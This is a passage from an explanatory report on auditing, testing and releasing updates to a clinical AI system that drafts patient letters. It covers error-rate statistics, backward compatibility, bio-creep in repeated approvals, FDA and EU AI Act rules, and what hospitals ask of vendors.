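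| Random audit | A doctor checks letters that a program has picked by chance, including ones nobody edited | About 2 minutes a letter | Errors in cases that usually go unchecked | Anchoring, unless the audit is also blind |
| Second opinion | Another doctor, preferably from a different hospital, checks the same letter independently | Twice the reviewing time | Habits of one doctor or one hospital | Habits of the whole profession |
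| Later outcomes | Staff compare letters with what happened to the patients | Little work if the data exist, but months of waiting | Shared habits and approval-seeking | Effects that the model itself had on the outcomes |

Second opinions can also show roughly how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose one doctor finds 60 errors in a batch of letters, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second doctor found half of the first one's errors, so she probably found about half of all errors. This suggests a total of 60 × 50 / 30 = 100, including about 20 that both doctors missed. The estimate assumes that the two overlook different things. If another batch has 100 errors and neither doctor would ever notice 40 of them, the same calculation gives only about 60.

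Each check can be limited to a sample of letters. Adam and colleagues recommend recording clinicians' opinions immediately before and after they see a prediction, but only for a small random group of patients, since doing so for every patient would disrupt their work. The clinicians can then see how much the model changes their opinions, and the team can leave out cases with unreliable predictions when it updates the model. The hospital still has to filter out ungrounded edits, because blind review can produce them too.

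The hospital could blindly review 100 randomly chosen letters each quarter, which would take about 17 hours. If the true error rate is 10%, this audit would typically find about ten errors and put the rate between 5% and 17%, which is imprecise but enough to show that a measured rate of 3% is too low. Dividing the measured rate by the audited rate also gives the share of errors the doctors catch, here 3% / 10% = 30%. If that share has fallen from 60%, the hospital should stop treating unedited letters as good examples until the doctors are reading them carefully again.

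## Testing and releasing an update

Even unbiased corrections can make a system worse once the hospital applies them. A new rule may affect letters it was not meant to cover, and retraining may weaken abilities that nobody meant to change. A regression is a case that the system handled well before an update but handles badly afterwards. Average scores hide regressions. If an update fixes 40 letters in every 1,000 and spoils 20 others, the error rate falls by two percentage points, but 20 patients get a worse letter than the old version would have written.

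### The release procedure

The easiest tests to run come first, and no patient depends on the new version until the sixth step. The example is the hospital's program for half-tablet doses.

1. Replay the corrected cases. The new version drafts the letters that had wrong half-tablet doses again, and all of them should now be right.
2. Test close variants, such as "½ tablet", "0.5 tab" or a quarter of a tablet.
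3. Test look-alikes outside the scope, such as "one tablet half an hour before breakfast". These doses should stay as they were.
4. Run the held-out set and report the results for each subgroup of patients.
5. Compare silently. For a few weeks both versions draft every letter, but doctors see only the old version's drafts.
6. Release the new version to a few users, such as one ward.
7. Watch the results as more wards start to use it.
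8. Keep a way back. The hospital saves the old version and practises restoring it before step 6.

The first step shows only that the update works on known cases, and a retrained model can pass by memorising them. The third step is easy to skip because nobody has complained about the cases it tests, but it is the most likely to catch a rule that is wrongly applied to a neighbouring class of cases, as FD-SCoPE's was to the questions about anti-VEGF agents.

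In a silent comparison, two drafts of one letter rarely match word for word, even if the same model writes both, so comparing the raw text would flag nearly every letter. A program can instead extract the doses, diagnoses and actions from both drafts and pass a doctor only the letters where these differ. If the versions disagree on 5% of 2,000 letters, the doctor has 100 pairs to read, and should preferably not know which version wrote which draft. This comparison misses errors that both versions make. It also can't show how doctors will react to the new drafts, so a small release follows.

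Not every change needs every step in full:

| Step | Stored correction | Written rule | Retrained model | Changed objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected cases | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, once experts have revised the right answers |
| Close variants | A few | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Look-alikes | Yes, to set the matching threshold | Yes, including cases that other rules cover | Yes | Yes, at the edge of the area of use |
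| Held-out set | A sample, whenever the store has grown a lot | The letters the rule changes, and a sample of the rest | All of it | A new set that fits the new goal |
| Silent comparison | No | If the rule affects many letters | Yes | Yes, with experts judging the differences |
| Small release | No | If the rule affects many letters | Yes | Yes, with feedback from the letters' readers |
| What to watch | How often the system retrieves it | How often it applies, and to which letters | Errors in each subgroup | Whether the new goal is met |
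| Way back | Delete the entry | Switch off the rule | Restore the saved weights | Restore the old version and its tests |

A changed objective takes the most work because some old tests, such as one that rewards long letters, are now wrong. Experts should revise the tests before they see the new version's output, or they may accept whatever it produces.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a doctor checks $n$ randomly chosen letters from the new version and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

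$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(0.05)$ is about −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% therefore takes about 300 letters without a failure, or ten hours at two minutes a letter. Ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000 letters and 100 hours.

A clean result on 300 letters gives much less assurance about small subgroups. With invented shares, the bounds look like this:

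| Group | Share of letters | Letters in a random 300 | Upper bound with no failures | Random letters needed to rule out 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100% | 300 | 1.0% | 300 |
| Patients over 85 | 20% | 60 | 4.9% | 1,500 |
| Patients on warfarin | 5% | 15 | 18% | 6,000 |
| Patients on dialysis | 2% | 6 | 39% | 15,000 |

For dialysis patients, the test can't rule out that more than a third of the letters are wrong. (The shortcut $3/n$ would give 50% here, but it works well only from about 30 cases upwards.) The hospital can select 300 letters about dialysis patients instead of checking 15,000 random letters. If it writes 50,000 letters a year, about 1,000 concern these patients, so collecting 300 takes nearly four months. Until then, it can keep using the old version for these patients or have a doctor check each of their letters against the chart.

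The hospital also has to decide in advance what to do if it finds a failure. One failure in 300 letters raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 475 letters with only one failure. If the hospital accepts only updates with no failures, it will reject many good ones. A version that fails in 0.5% of letters, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 letters without a failure, and even a version that fails in 0.1% has only a 74% chance.

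The formula also assumes the doctor notices every failure. If she notices only 60% of them, she needs to check about 500 letters without noticing a failure to rule out a true rate of 1%. The letters must also be a random sample of the work the system will do. Three hundred replayed corrections don't count, because the developers built the update to pass them.

### When a more accurate model makes its users worse

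People who work with a model learn where they can trust it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The model is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients.

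Suppose there are 1,000 patients, 200 of them elderly. The old model makes 50 mistakes, all on younger patients. The doctor checks its predictions for younger patients and corrects every mistake. The new model makes 20 mistakes, all on elderly patients, and she accepts every one because she no longer checks those cases. The update reduces the model's mistakes from 50 to 20 but increases the number that affect patients from 0 to 20.

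Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model $h_1$ got right that the new model also gets right:

$$C = \frac{n_{\text{both}}}{n_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{old}}$ is the number of cases the old model got right, and $n_{\text{both}}$ is the number both models got right. In the example, these are 950 and 930, so the score is 930/950, or 0.98, but for elderly patients it is only 180/200, or 0.90. The hospital should therefore calculate the score for each subgroup, especially for the cases doctors have stopped checking.

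To test the effect on people, the researchers hired online workers to play a game with an AI assistant. In each of 150 rounds, the assistant judged whether an object was defective. The player could accept its answer, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or use a calculation that was always right but earned nothing. At first the assistant was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn where it failed, such as on blue squares.

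Halfway through, some players got an assistant that was right 85% of the time. When the update introduced no new kinds of error (say, failures only on small blue squares), players earned more. When it introduced new ones, they earned less than players whose assistant stayed at 80%, because they had to learn again when to trust it. The game showed players the result of every round, whereas a ward doctor may never hear about a wrong letter, so she would probably take longer to adjust. But she knows medicine, while the game gave players no way to judge the objects themselves.

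Ordinary retraining doesn't produce compatible updates by itself. Bansal and colleagues trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, for three tasks and two model types. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Task | Type of model | AUC, old to new | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.72 |
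| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 to 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 to 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 to 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every new model ranked cases better than its predecessor, but one made errors on 60% of the cases its predecessor had got right. The danger is probably smaller for mature systems, because a model trained on only 200 examples is likely to be erratic, and deployed models have usually been trained on far more.

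Developers can train for compatibility by adding a penalty to the loss $L$:

$$L_c = L + \lambda_c \cdot \mathbb{1}(h_1(x) = y) \cdot L$$

The middle factor is 1 if the old model got the case right and 0 otherwise, so with $\lambda_c = 1$ the cases it got right count twice. In the experiments with logistic regression, developers could gain some compatibility with almost no loss in performance, but high compatibility reduced performance. Training the new model to imitate the old one is a poor substitute, because the new model also copies the old one's mistakes. Whatever the score, the hospital should tell doctors which kinds of cases have become less reliable, since they can't see this from the drafts.

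### How acceptable updates add up to a worse model

Most release rules allow a small loss, because requiring improvement on every measure would block nearly all updates, but these losses can accumulate. Drug-trial researchers use the term bio-creep for a series of drugs in which each is nearly as good as the last, but the newest is clearly worse than the first. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same effect in simulated updates to diagnostic software.

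Their basic rule accepts an update if it improves either sensitivity or specificity and lowers the other by no more than five percentage points. Suppose the first update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the second raises sensitivity by 1.25 points and lowers specificity by 2.5. Each passes when compared with the version before it. Together they leave both sensitivity and specificity 1.25 points lower than at the start, and a developer can repeat the pair indefinitely.

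The outcome depends on which earlier versions an update has to match. In one simulation, the developer kept proposing slightly worse models. In another, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between getting worse and getting better.

| Versions each update has to match | Final sensitivity, worsening proposals | Final sensitivity, rising and falling proposals |
|---|---|---|
| None (no updates allowed) | 78.8% | 69.7% |
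| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing only with the last version allowed bio-creep: sensitivity fell, and specificity fell from 78.7% to 71.9%. Comparing only with the first version prevented most of that loss but let the developer give up later gains. Only comparing with every approved version did well in both simulations. This method has a drawback when updates are good: in a simulation with large, steady improvements, average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3%, against 77.1% when comparing only with the last version.

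Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a bad update will pass by luck. A version that fails in 1% of letters has a 5% chance of getting through 300 without a failure. If the developer submits ten such versions, each tested on new letters, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Feng and colleagues' stricter policies therefore limit the total risk of wrong approvals within a period, and each new proposal uses up part of that limit. They also allow testing only on data collected after the developer proposed the update. The hospital can do the same by drawing new held-out letters for each release, because developers who keep seeing results from one set gradually fit the model to it.

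These safeguards work only while the patients and their records stay much the same. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of the models change over time, even the strict policy approved bad updates. Final sensitivity was 63.3%, compared with 77.3% if the model had never been updated. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), presents approval policies for such shifting data. Feng and colleagues also suggest that experts review the whole system every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. The hospital should at least keep the first version and occasionally run it on new letters as a fixed baseline.

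### Watching the release and going back

A small release has to last long enough to reveal rare errors. Suppose one ward writes 20 letters a day, the update adds an error to 1% of them, and doctors catch 60% of the errors. The release would then have to run for about 25 days, or 500 letters, to have a 95% chance of producing even one correction, so a first week without corrections is weak evidence that the update is safe.

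An increase in common errors shows up sooner, but only if it is large. If doctors used to correct 6% of letters, the hospital should expect about 30 corrections in 500. Chance alone would seldom push the count above 40, so 45 would be a warning. But a real rise to 7% would add only five corrections and go unnoticed. The count also falls if doctors read less carefully once they trust the new version, so the hospital still needs random audits and blind review. A single serious error, such as a tenfold dose, should be enough to pause the release. The hospital should write this rule down beforehand, when nobody yet has a reason to excuse the result.

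Monitoring has to continue even if nobody changes the model, because the conditions it works in change. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine, which alters the images a model receives. In the invented hospital, a new layout for medication charts could similarly affect the letters.

Rolling back an update means restoring everything that shaped the output: the weights, the written instructions, the correction store, the thresholds and the software that assembles the patient's record. If the hospital restores last month's weights but keeps this month's instructions, it runs a combination nobody has tested. A rollback doesn't undo what the faulty version has already done, so staff have to trace its letters, correct those that matter, and keep them out of the training data. They can do this only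 if every letter carries the version number of the system that drafted it. Doctors who have adapted to the new version also need to hear about the switch, because going back is another change for them.

### The law in December 2026

In the United States, predetermined change control plans let medical device makers introduce listed changes without a new application. The FDA's final guidance for devices with AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. An earlier version, from December 2024, divides the method into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, much of which the release procedure above also covers.

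*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the changes in a plan must be limited, verifiable and within the device's intended use, and that the maker must check that the device's other specifications don't get worse. This check amounts to a regression test. A plan can therefore cover retraining on a known class of errors, but not a strategic correction that gives the device a new use. Having a plan also doesn't necessarily mean that a device learns by itself. Healthcare Dive reported in late 2024 that the FDA had authorised such plans but had not yet authorised any AI device that adapts during use.

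The U.S. Code also blocks one route to bio-creep. Many makers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one, called the predicate. Only the version that the FDA cleared or approved before any planned changes can serve as a predicate. A competitor therefore can't get a device cleared by comparing it with the latest of several slightly weakened versions. Within a single plan, a maker can guard against bio-creep in a similar way by testing each update against every approved version.

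Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers high-risk systems that continue to learn. It requires developers to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. It also names backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. Article 15 doesn't define "continue to learn", so it's unclear whether the rule covers a model that a hospital retrains on edits every few months. A cautious developer would assume that it does, since the edits contain the model's own words.

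Nobody has to comply with Article 15(4) yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force in July, applies the requirement from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products under the laws listed in Annex I, which include the rules on medical devices. Systems already in use before those dates come under the requirement only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For an older system, a large update may therefore bring legal duties that a series of small ones would not. This gives makers a reason to prefer a series of small updates, which is the pattern that allows bio-creep.

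### What hospitals ask of vendors after launch

Hospitals have put more effort into approving AI than into overseeing it after launch. According to DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026), nearly all health systems now have a committee and a validation study for new tools, but it is much less clear who checks those tools for drift eighteen months later. A report on an industry roundtable by HLTH (2026) similarly found that most health systems have no single team with real accountability after launch. Both sources rely on discussions among managers rather than counts of hospitals.

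Maintaining clinical AI is also expensive, and Diaz (2026) reports in *Mayo AI chief* that the Mayo Clinic's costs are "far higher" than its chief AI officer expected. This helps to explain why hospitals want vendors to share the work. In *‘AI is a living organism’*, Dyrda (2026) presents the views of two chief medical information officers, at Endeavor Health and Johns Hopkins, on vendors' accountability after launch. Similarly, the American Medical Association assigns distinct duties to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations in a new brief, and argues that each should answer for its own part (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

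For the invented hospital, the release procedure suggests what to put in the contract:

- The vendor announces every change in advance, including changes to a model that it buys from another company.
- It supplies test results for each subgroup and a list of known regressions, as well as the average.
- The hospital can run the new version silently on its own letters before the switch.
- The old version stays available for an agreed period, since a hospital that uses a model over the internet can't save the weights itself.
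- The vendor names a person who receives reports of faults, and agrees how quickly it will respond.

The hospital should also negotiate how often the vendor releases updates. Checking 300 letters takes ten hours per release, or 120 hours a year with monthly updates and 40 with quarterly ones. Urgent safety fixes can't wait for the next quarterly release, but they are usually narrow enough for a smaller test.
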